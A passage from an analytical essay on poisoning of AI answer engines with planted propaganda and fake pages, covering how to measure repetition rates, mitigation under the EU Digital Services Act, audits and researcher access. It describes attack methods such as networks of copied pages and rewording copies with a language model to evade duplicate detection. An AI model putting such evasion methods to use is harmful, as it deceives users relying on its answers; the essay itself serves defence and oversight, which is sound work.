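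The interval is much too narrow if the 300 answers come from 30 questions asked ten times each. A chatbot that repeats a claim once is likely to repeat it again, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. This effect was strong in the results of Alyukov and colleagues. Nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the 416 answers, so it linked to the network in roughly three answers out of ten. Two unrelated answers would then differ on whether they linked to it about 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Copilot's answers to the same prompt differed in only 3–4% of cases.

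Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ measures how alike the runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs and ρ at 0.9, the divisor is 9.1, so the 300 answers are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. The measured rate is still 5%, but the interval is now about 1% to 18%. NewsGuard's results from 450 answers in March 2025 also depend heavily on which 15 claims it chose.

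Repeated runs are still useful because they show how stable an answer is. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating it as fact. A single run would have classed the model as safe or unsafe by chance. But testers who can collect more answers usually learn more about a campaign by asking new questions than by repeating old ones.

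Larger samples do not correct scoring mistakes. Suppose the scorer, human or automated, wrongly marks 2% of clean answers as repetitions. About six of the 15 repetitions would then be errors, and the true rate would be close to 3%. Scoring 90,000 answers the same way would give a very precise figure with the same error. A tester can estimate the error by having several people score a random subset of answers without seeing the original scores.

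If the answers to 300 distinct questions repeat no planted claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size. Testing 300 questions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 7,200 questions, slightly more than Greene and Shapiro's system generated. Automation has therefore made such a test feasible, although people who know each country would still need to check the questions and the scoring.

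### From a rate to exposure

A rate for questions about planted claims says nothing about how many people see them. For that, a provider needs to know how often people ask about the targeted topics. Suppose an answer engine handles 100 million searches a month in the EU, 0.1% of them concern targeted topics, and 5% of those answers repeat a planted claim:

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000 answers a month.

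The interval from the test gives a range of 3,100 to 8,100 answers. The 0.1% is usually much less certain than the 5% rate. If it were 0.01% or 1%, the result would be 500 or 50,000 answers. Researchers outside the company can measure the rate reasonably well, but only the provider knows what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues therefore want AI companies to release aggregate data on how people use their chatbots.

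The calculation also goes wrong if the rate and the question count cover different sets of questions. The 5% rate comes from questions about planted claims, but most people who ask about a targeted topic ask something more general. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 questions touch a planted claim, and the rate for the rest is 0.5%, the total is 10,000 × 0.05 + 90,000 × 0.005 = 950 answers. Applying the 5% rate to all 100,000 questions would give 5,000 answers, about five times too many.

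Five thousand answers containing a planted claim could deceive fewer or more than 5,000 people. Some users ask twice, notice a caveat, or already know the claim is false, while others may pass an answer on to many people.

A monthly average for the whole Union can also hide a campaign in one small country. Suppose that, in the week before an election, users there ask 10,000 questions about candidates and voting rules in the national language. Few reliable pages exist in that language, and the answer engine repeats planted claims in 20% of its answers. That makes 2,000 false answers in a week for a small electorate. Added to the 5,000 from the rest of the Union, they raise the overall rate from 5% to about 6.4% (7,000 ÷ 110,000). This is still inside the interval from the 300-question test, so a provider looking only at the average would see nothing unusual.

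Timing is another problem, because testers can only ask about claims they know of. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Questions written in September could not have included the accusation, so to measure its spread before voting ended, a tester would have had to spot the video, write new questions and run them within days.

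## Choosing measures against poisoning

If OpenAI finds that planted pages pose a systemic risk, Article 35 requires it to reduce that risk with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The measures must suit the specific risk, and OpenAI must pay particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. The Article, reproduced in Prighter's *Mitigation of risks*, lists eleven kinds of measure, six of which suit planted pages well.

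| Article 35(1) | Kind of measure | What it could mean for an answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Adapting design or functioning | Refusing or redirecting some questions, or always searching before answering them |
| (b) | Adapting terms and conditions | A published rule against planted pages |
| (d) | Testing and adapting algorithmic systems | Ranking sources, grouping copies, correcting the model |
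| (f) | Reinforcing internal processes | A team that looks for new campaigns |
| (h) | Cooperating with other providers through codes and protocols | Sharing the names of planted sites |
| (i) | Giving users more information | Showing sources and disagreement |

Point (c), on content moderation, fits badly because the DSA defines content moderation as action against content that recipients of the service have provided, and a propagandist's own website is not such content. The list only gives examples, so OpenAI can still demote the site under point (d). Point (e) covers advertising. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. A seller whose planted pages OpenAI has excluded should not be able to buy an ad beside the answer instead.

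### Ranking sources

Software scores the pages that a search finds and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the model. The provider can lower the scores of sites that it connects with a known network and raise those of sites with a good record.

Section 4.5 of the July 2026 report by the European Board for Digital Services describes measures that search engines already use. Some providers limit exposure by ranking and filtering results rather than removing them broadly. Some employ human raters to test the ranking, and some put official channels first when people search for election terms. For searches about self-harm and similar subjects, some show high-authority content and direct people to friends, family and professionals. The report covers only two search engines, Google Search and Bing, so "some providers" may mean a single company. None of these measures is specific to generated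 answers or planted pages.

Demotion affects a site's owner more harshly in an answer engine than on a results page. Users can still scroll down to a demoted page in search results, but a page that the software doesn't pass to the model contributes nothing to the answer, so a small demotion can amount to removal.

Language models can help with the scoring. Citing a review by Ziyou Yan, Çetin and colleagues report that Bing used models to describe pages and judge their quality, which cut clickbait sources by 31%, low-authority content by 35% and duplicates by 76%, and increased authoritative content by 18%. These figures are encouraging, but they describe Bing's general mix of results, not its performance against an opponent who studies the ranking and adapts.

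Even an accurate detector can block many legitimate outlets, because planted sites are rare. Suppose an index contains 10,000 news sites, 150 of them planted, and a detector catches 90% of the planted sites but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 135 planted sites and about 99 honest ones, so 42% of the flagged sites are legitimate. Human review before any exclusion would reduce the number of honest sites blocked, but it requires people who can read the sites. The owner of an honest site may also never learn why it was excluded, since the DSA's duty to give reasons for removals protects users of hosting services and probably does not cover owners of indexed pages.

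Strict ranking does more harm in small languages. Scores based on links from other sites favour outlets with many readers, and few Maltese or Estonian outlets have a large readership. If the software rejects most local pages, the model has to rely on foreign ones, which may not cover a local candidate. Blocking also leaves data voids in place, which may be why GDI's exclusion of 191 suspect sites barely changed Claude's answers.

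The provider also has to decide which sources count as reliable. For a voting date it can rely on the electoral authority, but no official source can settle whether a minister has done a good job. Criteria about a site's conduct are easier to defend than criteria about its opinions. Without judging a site's politics, a provider can check whether it hides its owner, invents its authors or copies its articles.

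### Counting independent sources

Suppose a shopper asks whether the rival's heat pumps fail in frost, and ChatGPT fetches ten pages. Eight are copies from one network that repeat the false claim. The other two are independent tests that found no problem. The false claim leads 8 to 2 by number of pages but trails 1 to 2 by number of independent sources.

To count sources, the software compares the pages in pairs, for instance by measuring how many short strings of words they share, and groups similar pages. It then passes one page from each group to the model. Although the model does not count how many pages make a claim, eight repetitions of it would fill most of the text the model works from. Grouping also frees seven places for pages that the copies had crowded out.

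If the software overlooks *k* of the eight copies and groups the rest, the network counts as 1 + *k* sources. One overlooked copy produces a 2 to 2 tie, and two give the network a 3 to 2 majority. A poisoner can make the software overlook copies by having a language model reword each one until the texts no longer match. The provider then needs other evidence of common control, such as a shared server, simultaneous publication or the same fictitious testing institute.

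Honest sites share some of these features too. Thousands of unrelated businesses use the same hosting company or page template. The software would count eight newspapers that print one news agency's report as one source, which is reasonable, since only one newsroom checked the story. But if it merges the two independent tests because both quote the same technical standard, the count falls to 1 to 1.

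Grouping can't help where no independent source exists, because the network still counts as one source against none. The most useful thing ChatGPT can do then is tell the user that it found a single source and no confirmation.

### Refusing and redirecting

A provider can also keep the model from answering at all. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues call this active moderation in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025). A separate layer checks for risky questions or answers and shows a fixed message instead of the model's answer. Copilot told users that it couldn't respond to the topic and pointed them to Bing's search results. Copilot's web page code suggests that Microsoft added the layer in May 2024, a month before the European Parliament elections.

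Stanusch and colleagues tested such safeguards in Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini with questions in ten languages about the 2024 European and American elections. They changed one element of a question at a time, for example "EU election" to "US election", and repeated each version because chatbots' answers vary. If the refusal rate changed, the altered words had probably triggered the block. The researchers found major inconsistencies between languages, such as the gap between Copilot's English and German refusal rates.

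This audit measured whether a block appeared, not whether the answers that got through were true. The products have also changed since 2024.

Whether refusing to answer is proportionate depends on how many answers the campaign has reached. In the small country with 10,000 election questions in a week, where 20% of answers repeat planted claims, refusing every question would prevent 2,000 false answers and withhold 8,000 others. At a rate of 5%, the provider would withhold 19 unaffected answers for each false one it prevented. Refusal would then be hard to call proportionate, especially as some users would turn to a less careful service.

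Users lose much less from being redirected to an official page when that page answers their question. Someone who asks when polling stations close loses almost nothing if ChatGPT links to the electoral authority instead of answering. Redirecting works badly for questions about a candidate's record, because the authority's page doesn't answer them.

### Showing sources and disagreement

Naming sources in an answer lets users see who is behind a claim, but a link to a good source does not guarantee a faithful summary. EFCSN describes how the British fact-checking group Full Fact corrected exaggerated figures for a London rally. Organisers had claimed three million people, while the police estimated 110,000 to 150,000. Google's search snippet showed a fragment of the correction out of context, suggesting "over a million". In 10–15% of searches for Full Fact's recent work, snippets suggested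 the opposite of its conclusion. Those snippets were extracts from pages, but a model that rewrites its sources can make the same kind of mistake.

The evidence for warning labels is better. EFCSN cites a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%, with somewhat smaller effects among people who distrust fact-checkers. EFCSN's members earn money from fact-checking for platforms, so the organisation has an interest in the result. The study tested labels on headlines, and a warning inside a fluent AI-written paragraph may be easier to miss.

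An answer engine that shows disagreement has to describe it carefully. Saying only that "reports conflict" gives the network's claim the same weight as the independent tests. The engine would do better to explain that two tests found no problem and that the contrary claim comes from sites that appear to share an owner. The provider then has to be confident about the ownership, because a mistake would damage an honest business.

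### Correcting learned claims

Ranking and grouping have no effect on a claim that the model repeats from memory. The simplest remedy is to make ChatGPT search before it answers questions on affected topics, so that current pages can correct the model. The search can also return planted pages, so this remedy works only if ranking and grouping work too.

The provider can also filter the model's answers by comparing them with known false claims. EFCSN's members are building a shared European repository of fact-checks, which they expected to open in 2026. One fact-check can cover many repetitions of a claim. According to EFCSN, Facebook used about 150,000 articles to label around 35 million posts in the EU in roughly six months, or about 230 posts per article. The filter works only for claims that someone has already checked, and small countries have few fact-checkers.

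Further training can change the model itself but can have side effects. Stanusch and colleagues recall that Google adjusted Gemini to show diverse people in its images, after which it drew a Black woman when asked for a pope. Training a model to reject one false report about a government could similarly lead it to reject true ones.

It is better to keep planted text out of the training data in the first place. Some providers told the Board that they have safeguards against training on illegal content or content that breaks their policies. A planted product review may be legal, so these safeguards may not cover it unless the provider has a policy against it. This gives OpenAI a practical reason to publish a rule against planted pages, which would also let website owners know what OpenAI forbids.

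### Sharing indicators

Each company sees only part of a campaign. A search provider can see when hundreds of similar pages appear in its index, while a chatbot developer may see the accounts used to write them. The companies can exchange indicators, which are traces that identify a campaign, such as domain names, server addresses and the names of invented experts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved and found that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. Assistants that search the web might still fetch the site, so naming the institute publicly lets other companies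 check their own indexes.

Bertuzzi reported that the EU official Chiara Zannini's appeal for cooperation against LLM grooming came alongside a report that Russia and China increasingly use AI for information manipulation, including by polluting training data. The Board says some providers already share data across platforms to detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

Shared lists also spread mistakes. If five companies adopt one list, one analyst's misjudgment can remove a newspaper from all five assistants. Companies can limit the damage by giving each entry supporting evidence and an expiry date, and by deciding for themselves what to block. They should also avoid sharing users' conversations, which reveal far more than a list of domains.

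### The Commission's election guidelines

The most detailed official advice on these measures concerns elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommends measures under Article 35(3), which allows the Commission to present best practices for specific risks. The guidelines do not prescribe a fixed set of measures, but a provider that does not follow them must still show that its own measures satisfy Article 35.

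The passages on generative AI start from the risk that deepfakes or a model's own errors will mislead voters. Several of the recommendations also work against planted pages. Providers should try to base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and make sure that citations do not misrepresent what they cite. They should show the concrete sources of an answer where possible and warn users about errors.

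The guidelines also recommend that testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. To test for poisoning, a team could publish harmless invented claims on sites it controls, check whether ChatGPT repeats them and then delete the pages.

Providers should also set performance measures, including the accuracy of answers on election topics, and compare versions of a system. Suppose OpenAI asks ChatGPT 300 questions about planted claims, with and without grouping, and the number of answers repeating those claims falls from 15 without grouping to 6 with it. Grouping appears to help, but OpenAI would also need to test ordinary questions, including some in small languages, to find out whether other answers got worse.

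Other recommendations fit less well. The section on manipulation of the service mostly concerns fake accounts, botnets and paid influencers, though it also mentions coordinated "inauthentic content creation". The advice on incidents is more useful because it covers events both on and off the platform. Under this advice, providers would set up and test a response procedure beforehand, involve senior managers and exchange information quickly with other companies and outside experts.

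In its guidelines, the European Commission wants measures in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and for at least a month afterwards. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, about three months after OpenAI's duties begin, so OpenAI has little time to test safeguards in French. The Commission also wants providers to have staff with local knowledge and language skills. The guidelines contain no specific advice on planted product recommendations or fake clinics, although the Commission suggests that providers may keep suitable measures running outside elections.

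### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Code turns some of these ideas into commitments that companies can sign. It contains 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to *The Code*, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website. It has been part of the DSA framework since 1 July 2025, and auditors check signatories' compliance every year. Providers of very large services also report every six months. The European Commission announced the first reports under the new status in March 2026 (*Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026).

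Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission considers that a very large service's compliance with it may count as an appropriate measure under Article 35. The Commission also calls the Code a "significant and meaningful benchmark". The Board says that better compliance will improve its view of a provider's mitigation.

The Code was written before ChatGPT existed, and some of its commitments are more useful against poisoning than others. Commitment 14 requires policies against manipulative behaviour, but its examples mostly involve accounts, such as fake profiles and bots. Commitment 15 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate content, but not false material that those systems take in. Commitments 16 and 18 apply well to poisoning. Under Commitment 16, companies share information with each other about influence operations. Under Commitment 18, signatories promote authoritative information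 by transparent criteria and act against web pages that persistently break their rules.

Signatories choose which commitments apply to them and name the services they cover. The main AI providers have made very different choices.

| Provider | Code of Conduct on Disinformation, February 2025 list | Code on the transparency of AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed for Search, YouTube and Advertising | Signed |
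| Microsoft | Signed for Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Ads | Signed |
| Meta | Signed for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp | Signed |
| OpenAI | Not on the list | Signed |
| Anthropic | Not on the list | Signed |
| Mistral | Not on the list | Signed |

Google did not include the Gemini app among the services it named. X is also missing from the list (The Star, *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*, 2025). The Code remains open to new signatories, and the French climate media association QuotaClimat joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, 2026). The Commission did not list ChatGPT among the services for the 2026 reports (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*). If OpenAI signed in January 2027, it would have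 until July to carry out its commitments.

The other code, which accompanies the AI Act, does little against poisoning. If models marked the text they write, a search system could recognise machine-written pages, but a poisoner can use a model that leaves no mark. Marks also would not distinguish poisoned pages from the machine-written text that many honest businesses publish.

### Measures in a crisis

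Article 36, which Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism* reproduces, lets the Commission require a provider to act in an emergency. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*, negotiators added the mechanism in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it provoked strong reactions from civil society groups.

A crisis in this sense exists only when exceptional events seriously endanger public health or security in the EU or a large part of it. This excludes most poisoning. Misleading advice on heat pumps would never qualify, and a fake cancer clinic probably wouldn't either. Election propaganda would qualify only if it also threatened public security, for example by provoking violence. Planted pages that give dangerous medical instructions during an epidemic would be the clearest case.

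The Commission can use the mechanism only if the Board recommends it. Its decision can require the provider to assess its contribution to the threat, take measures and report on them. These actions must be strictly necessary and may last up to three months, with an extension of up to three more. The provider chooses the measures, so the Commission couldn't order OpenAI to block a particular site under Article 36. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective, it can require the provider to review them, but it must consult the Board first.

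These steps take time, and a campaign that appears two days before a vote could be over before the Board has met. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols that companies can prepare in advance. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (September 2026) called the DSA's crisis response "patchy". Against a sudden campaign, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the response procedure it had already tested.

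## Auditing the provider's work

At least once a year, OpenAI must pay an outside organisation to audit its compliance with the DSA. Article 37 sets the basic rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on method. The Commission adopted the regulation in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, and its Recital 25 mentions "chat functionalities" built on large language models as something an auditor may have to examine.

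### Who may audit, and what they can see

OpenAI chooses its own auditor, within limits set by Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. The auditor can't have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the twelve months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

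The ban on other services covers even one-off tests. If OpenAI hired a security firm in spring 2027 to test how easily planted pages get into ChatGPT's answers, that firm couldn't audit OpenAI later that year. Ordinary financial auditing does not disqualify a firm. The rule protects independence, but it may exclude some of the people who know the problem best.

Few accounting firms have experience attacking language models, so the audit regulation lets them pool expertise by forming a consortium or hiring subcontractors. Every member of the group must be independent of the provider.

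Before the audit starts, OpenAI must describe the internal controls it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must also hand over the benchmarks it relies on and all its past and present measurements. The auditor can demand any data it needs, including personal data, and can use test environments and question staff. OpenAI must also help the auditor obtain information held by contractors, which could include the search providers that supply ChatGPT with results. An auditor could therefore see pages that ChatGPT fetched but did not cite, if someone kept a record of them.

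### From conclusions to an opinion

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty and needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the audit regulation defines as high but not absolute. If it can't reach that level, it must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes an audit by the accounting firm EY of Google Search and four other Google services, covering 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025. EY found that the services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but gave all five a negative overall opinion. Google complains that this "binary standard" does not give "an accurate view of each service's level of compliance".

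Google has a point. Google Shopping received a negative conclusion because one of its policies lacked a summary, and YouTube received one because many of its terms were missing from some official EU languages. Google had fixed 11 of the 21 problems behind the negative conclusions by the end of the audit. But the 94% is no better as a guide to risk. Each of the five services had about 70 audited obligations, so a service that failed only in its duty to reduce systemic risks would still score almost 99%. Assessing the risk from planted claims requires the separate conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

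### When ChatGPT's reports are due

Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires OpenAI to complete its first risk assessment by the day its extra duties start. The trade site PPC Land (2026) puts that day at the end of December 2026, while the European Commission wrote "by January 2027". Both may be right, because the duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. According to the Commission, audit reports for the first 19 designated services were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, depending on when each provider acknowledged receipt.

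| Step | Latest date, if OpenAI received the decision on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| First risk assessment | 31 December 2026 |
| Second risk assessment | End of December 2027 |
| First audit report | End of December 2027 |
| OpenAI's reply to the auditor's recommendations | End of January 2028 |
| Publication | End of March 2028 |

The first audit can't cover a whole year, because the auditor must finish its report within twelve months of the duties starting. EY took almost three months to report after Google's audited period ended. If OpenAI's auditor takes as long, the first audit will cover roughly January to September 2027. That would include the French presidential election in April, but a campaign in November 2027 would fall under the second audit, which the public might not see until spring 2029.

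It is less clear which risk assessment OpenAI must publish in spring 2028. Under the Commission's guidance on audit reports, providers must publish their latest assessment at that point. The Commission encourages them to publish their first-year assessment too, but does not require it. On this reading, OpenAI would have to publish its second assessment but never its first. Google apparently reads the Act differently. Its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), published that December, describes publication as voluntary and earlier than the Act requires, although EY had delivered that year's audit reports in August. If OpenAI took the same view, it would publish its first assessment in spring 2028 and could withhold the second until 2029.

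The audit cycle is slow. For example, the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024, but Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, according to the audit firm KPMG (2026), which compared the 2025 audit reports of 21 platforms and two search engines. Temu was not necessarily late, because its deadline fell around the end of that month.

OpenAI may black out parts of what it publishes, but under the Commission's guidance, redactions must be visible and exceptional. OpenAI must justify each one to the Commission and the national regulator. Information is confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure would cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection. OpenAI would find it hard to justify hiding how often planted claims get through, because that number would be little help to anyone planting them.

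### The audits of Google and Bing

Google's reply to EY contains recommendations on Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). This means that for each provision, at least one of Google's five services received a negative conclusion or a positive one with comments. Of the three, Article 34(2) covers intentional manipulation.

The audit period overlapped only briefly with AI Overviews in the EU. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Google launched the feature in a few member states in early 2025 and had extended it to all except France by October. EY's audit period ended on 31 May, so EY could not have tested most of the rollout, which falls in the third audit period starting the next day.

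Google had to assess the risks of AI Overviews before launching the feature in Europe. Ferrari (2025) reports in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* that the company submitted an extra risk assessment beforehand and that the Commission was still reviewing the feature in August 2025. An auditor must check whether a provider correctly identified the new functions that need such an assessment. This task will be larger for ChatGPT. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that generative AI changes rapidly through model updates and new features, and that OpenAI has little guidance to draw on. If OpenAI concludes that a new model is only a routine update, the auditor has to decide whether that was right.

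The audits of Bing and Google Play both start from the company's own statement about its compliance. Microsoft engaged Deloitte "to examine the assertion" of its Irish subsidiary that Bing complied with the Act (*Independent Accountant's Report*, 2024). Google (2025) lists "management's determinations" for each provision before EY's report. Accountants are used to this arrangement, and it makes clear who is responsible for what, but a company is unlikely to make a detailed statement about a risk it has not noticed. The audit regulation partly corrects for this by requiring the auditor to check whether the provider identified its risks appropriately, whatever its statement covers.

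Deloitte delivered its report in August 2024, during a dispute about generative AI in Bing. EUbusiness' *Brussels step up pressure on Bing over generative AI risks* describes a first information request on 14 March and a legally binding one with a deadline of 27 May. Such requests matter to auditors because the audit regulation requires them to test compliance with a duty when they have reasonable doubts about the provider's information, and signs from outside the company can raise those doubts.

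Bing's own reporting contains little that an auditor could use to assess how it handles planted pages. Microsoft uses information from outside organisations about influence operations to protect both "Bing search and Bing generative AI features", but it publishes no figures on the spam it detects. An auditor could confirm that the partnerships exist and that Microsoft acts on the tips. The auditor would have to collect its own data to find out whether fewer planted claims reach users.

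### Testing for planted claims

An auditor of ChatGPT would start with OpenAI's risk assessment. The auditor would check whether OpenAI considered planted pages, which languages it covered, and how it estimated their probability. Published tests found rates between 5% and about 70%. If OpenAI relied on the lowest rate, the auditor should ask why.

For services based on language models, recital 25 advises auditors to assess the provider's controls first and choose further tests based on how strong those controls are. Suppose OpenAI keeps a list of known networks and uses software to group copied pages. For each site exposed in public reports during the year, the auditor could compare the date of the report with the date OpenAI excluded the site. It could also test the grouping software, in a test environment, on copies reworded by a language model. These tests are easy to run and repeat because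 they do not depend on what ChatGPT happens to answer.

The auditor would then have to question ChatGPT directly. The audit regulation expressly mentions adversarial testing and tests on live systems, so the auditor could plant harmless invented claims. The auditor must also compare the risk before and after each measure. If OpenAI switched on a safeguard without first recording how often planted claims appeared, the auditor would have to recreate the old version to make that comparison.

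These tests are harder than tests of a results page. On a results page, a planted site is either in the list or it isn't, and the auditor can save the list as evidence. An answer engine may paraphrase the planted claim, so somebody has to judge whether the answer repeats it. The next run may also produce a different answer, so a single saved answer shows that ChatGPT can produce it but not how often it does.

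By autumn 2027, OpenAI may have replaced the model that answered questions in February. Even if it has kept that model, the pages ChatGPT would have found in February may have changed or disappeared. An auditor who starts at the end of the period can therefore only rely on OpenAI's own measurements for the earlier months. The auditor would do better to start in January and collect answers every month. This would also fit the sampling rules, which require a sample to represent the whole period and take account of changes to the service.

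The records may also be incomplete. Article 34(3) requires a provider to keep the documents that support its risk assessment for at least three years, but this requirement probably doesn't cover a record of which pages went into each answer. Without one, the auditor often can't trace a false claim to its source and might have to report that it could not reach a conclusion about the safeguards on retrieval.

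Auditors also have to decide how large a failure must be to matter. For several of Google's duties, such as publishing terms in every official language, EY used a materiality threshold of 5%. It counted a control as failing if it worked for less than 95% of the period, or if the error exceeded 5%. Under the first limit, a filter against planted pages could fail for 18 days a year and still pass, long enough to cover the last two weeks before an election. EY's threshold also includes "other material qualitative variance", which would let an auditor treat a short failure at a critical time as serious.

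### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose OpenAI states that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's answers on targeted topics cite a site from a list of known propaganda networks. The auditor randomly selects 300 different questions that users asked about these topics, checks one answer to each, and finds no such citation.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that all 300 answers were clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. That is just under the usual 5% limit on the risk of error, so the sample only just supports OpenAI's statement. The rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 300, also gives an upper limit of 1%. With 250 clean answers, the upper limit would be about 1.2%, and the statement would remain unproven.

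A single citation in the sample would raise the number of answers needed to 473, and two would raise it to 628. The auditor has to set the sample size in advance, because adding questions until the result supported the statement would raise the chance of passing a provider that should fail above 5%.

The test can also be unfair to OpenAI. If the true rate were 0.5%, the statement would be correct, but there would be only about a 22% chance that all 300 answers were clean. Otherwise, the sample would contain at least one citation and could not prove the statement, even though it was true. A larger sample would reduce this problem.

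A sample spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages would contain only 12 or 13 answers in each. Twelve clean answers in Latvian are compatible with a true rate as high as 22%, so a campaign aimed at Latvia could affect a fifth of the answers there without appearing in the audit. To support the 1% figure for each language in each of four model versions released during the year, the auditor would need 300 × 24 × 4 = 28,800 clean answers. This is feasible because software can compare citations with a list.

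Checking whether answers repeat a planted claim takes much more work than checking citations, since people who know the subject and the language have to read at least some of the answers. But citations can be a poor substitute. An audit of citations would have recorded a success in GDI's test with Claude, where excluding suspect sites removed nearly all the links to them but hardly any of the false answers.

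### Who pays and who sets the benchmark

An auditor that reaches harsh conclusions risks losing a client, because the provider pays for the audit and chooses who does it. Google appointed EY again for its second audit, and Article 37 would let it keep EY for up to ten years.

EY's results are some evidence that auditors criticise the companies that pay them. EY gave all five Google services a negative opinion, and nine of the problems that Google fixed during the second audit dated from the first. But most of the findings that Google describes in detail concern matters that are easy to check, such as missing translations. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect a judgement on whether a safeguard against manipulation is good enough, because a lenient auditor can find a reason to pass the client.

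The second criticism is that, under recital 22 of the audit regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the provider's own benchmarks. If the provider meets a benchmark that the auditor considers inadequate, recital 16 recommends the conclusion "positive with comments". OpenAI could therefore choose the 1% limit on citations, meet it and pass, even if ChatGPT kept repeating the same claims without links.

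The Commission chose this approach because Article 35 requires measures that suit the particular service, and no common standard exists for the acceptable rate of planted claims. Without the provider's benchmarks, each auditor would have to invent its own, and results for ChatGPT and Bing would be hard to compare. Auditors can base their comments on Commission guidelines or court rulings, and those comments can push a provider towards better benchmarks.

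The binding articles also go further than the recitals. Article 14 of the audit regulation requires the auditor to assess whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". If blocking listed sites barely changes how often ChatGPT repeats false claims, the measure is not effective, whatever the benchmark, and the auditor can reach a negative conclusion. The auditor would need its own evidence, though, and the tests that provide it cost far more than adding a comment about the benchmark.

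The Commission does not have to accept the auditor's view. Recital 1 of the audit regulation describes audits as only "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators, so a positive opinion would not prevent an investigation of ChatGPT.

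## Getting data as an outside researcher

Researchers who work for neither OpenAI nor its auditor can collect evidence of their own. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get data from a very large service, and both will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Vetted researchers at a research organisation |
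| Purpose | Detecting and understanding systemic risks | The same, and judging the provider's measures |
| Who decides | The researcher can start without permission, but the provider may ask for proof of eligibility | For OpenAI, the Irish regulator |
| Use against poisoning | Testing how often answers repeat planted claims | Learning which pages ChatGPT fetched and how often people ask about a topic |

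On both routes, researchers must disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what the project needs. The condition on commercial interests could exclude some of the most active testers, such as NewsGuard, which sells its ratings.

The legal scholar Daphne Keller notes in Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) that the public route covers research on risks but not on the measures against them. A nonprofit that repeats the same test every month will still see whether fewer planted claims appear in the answers.

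### What is public about a private answer

Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible" in the service's online interface. On a social network this means posts that anyone can open. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, when that person asks.

On the narrowest reading, public data must exist before anyone asks for it, so ChatGPT's would be little more than its directory of custom GPTs and the conversations that users have chosen to publish. Recital 98 gives this reading some support, because its examples are reactions, shares and comments on public pages and groups. But Article 40(12) names search engines as well as platforms, and a page of Google results doesn't exist until someone searches. On this reading, search engines would have very little data to share.

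The better reading is that ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own questions are publicly accessible, because anyone can put a question to ChatGPT, but that other users' chats, which the researcher cannot see, and the pages ChatGPT fetched without citing are not. OpenAI could object that a results page lists material that is already public, while ChatGPT's text is new. However, the provision covers data that the public can access, regardless of who wrote it. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the public route to apply to ChatGPT's interface but do not say which data it would cover.

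On this reading, access mostly means permission to ask many questions. If an account allowed 50 searches a day, one researcher would need 144 days to run the 7,200-question test in all official EU languages, and most campaigns would be over by then. The Commission has already objected to low limits and to fees in its decision on X. OpenAI could argue that each answer takes computing power to generate, unlike a stored post, but that is a reason to set a reasonable limit, not to refuse access.

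### Automated testing and the terms of service

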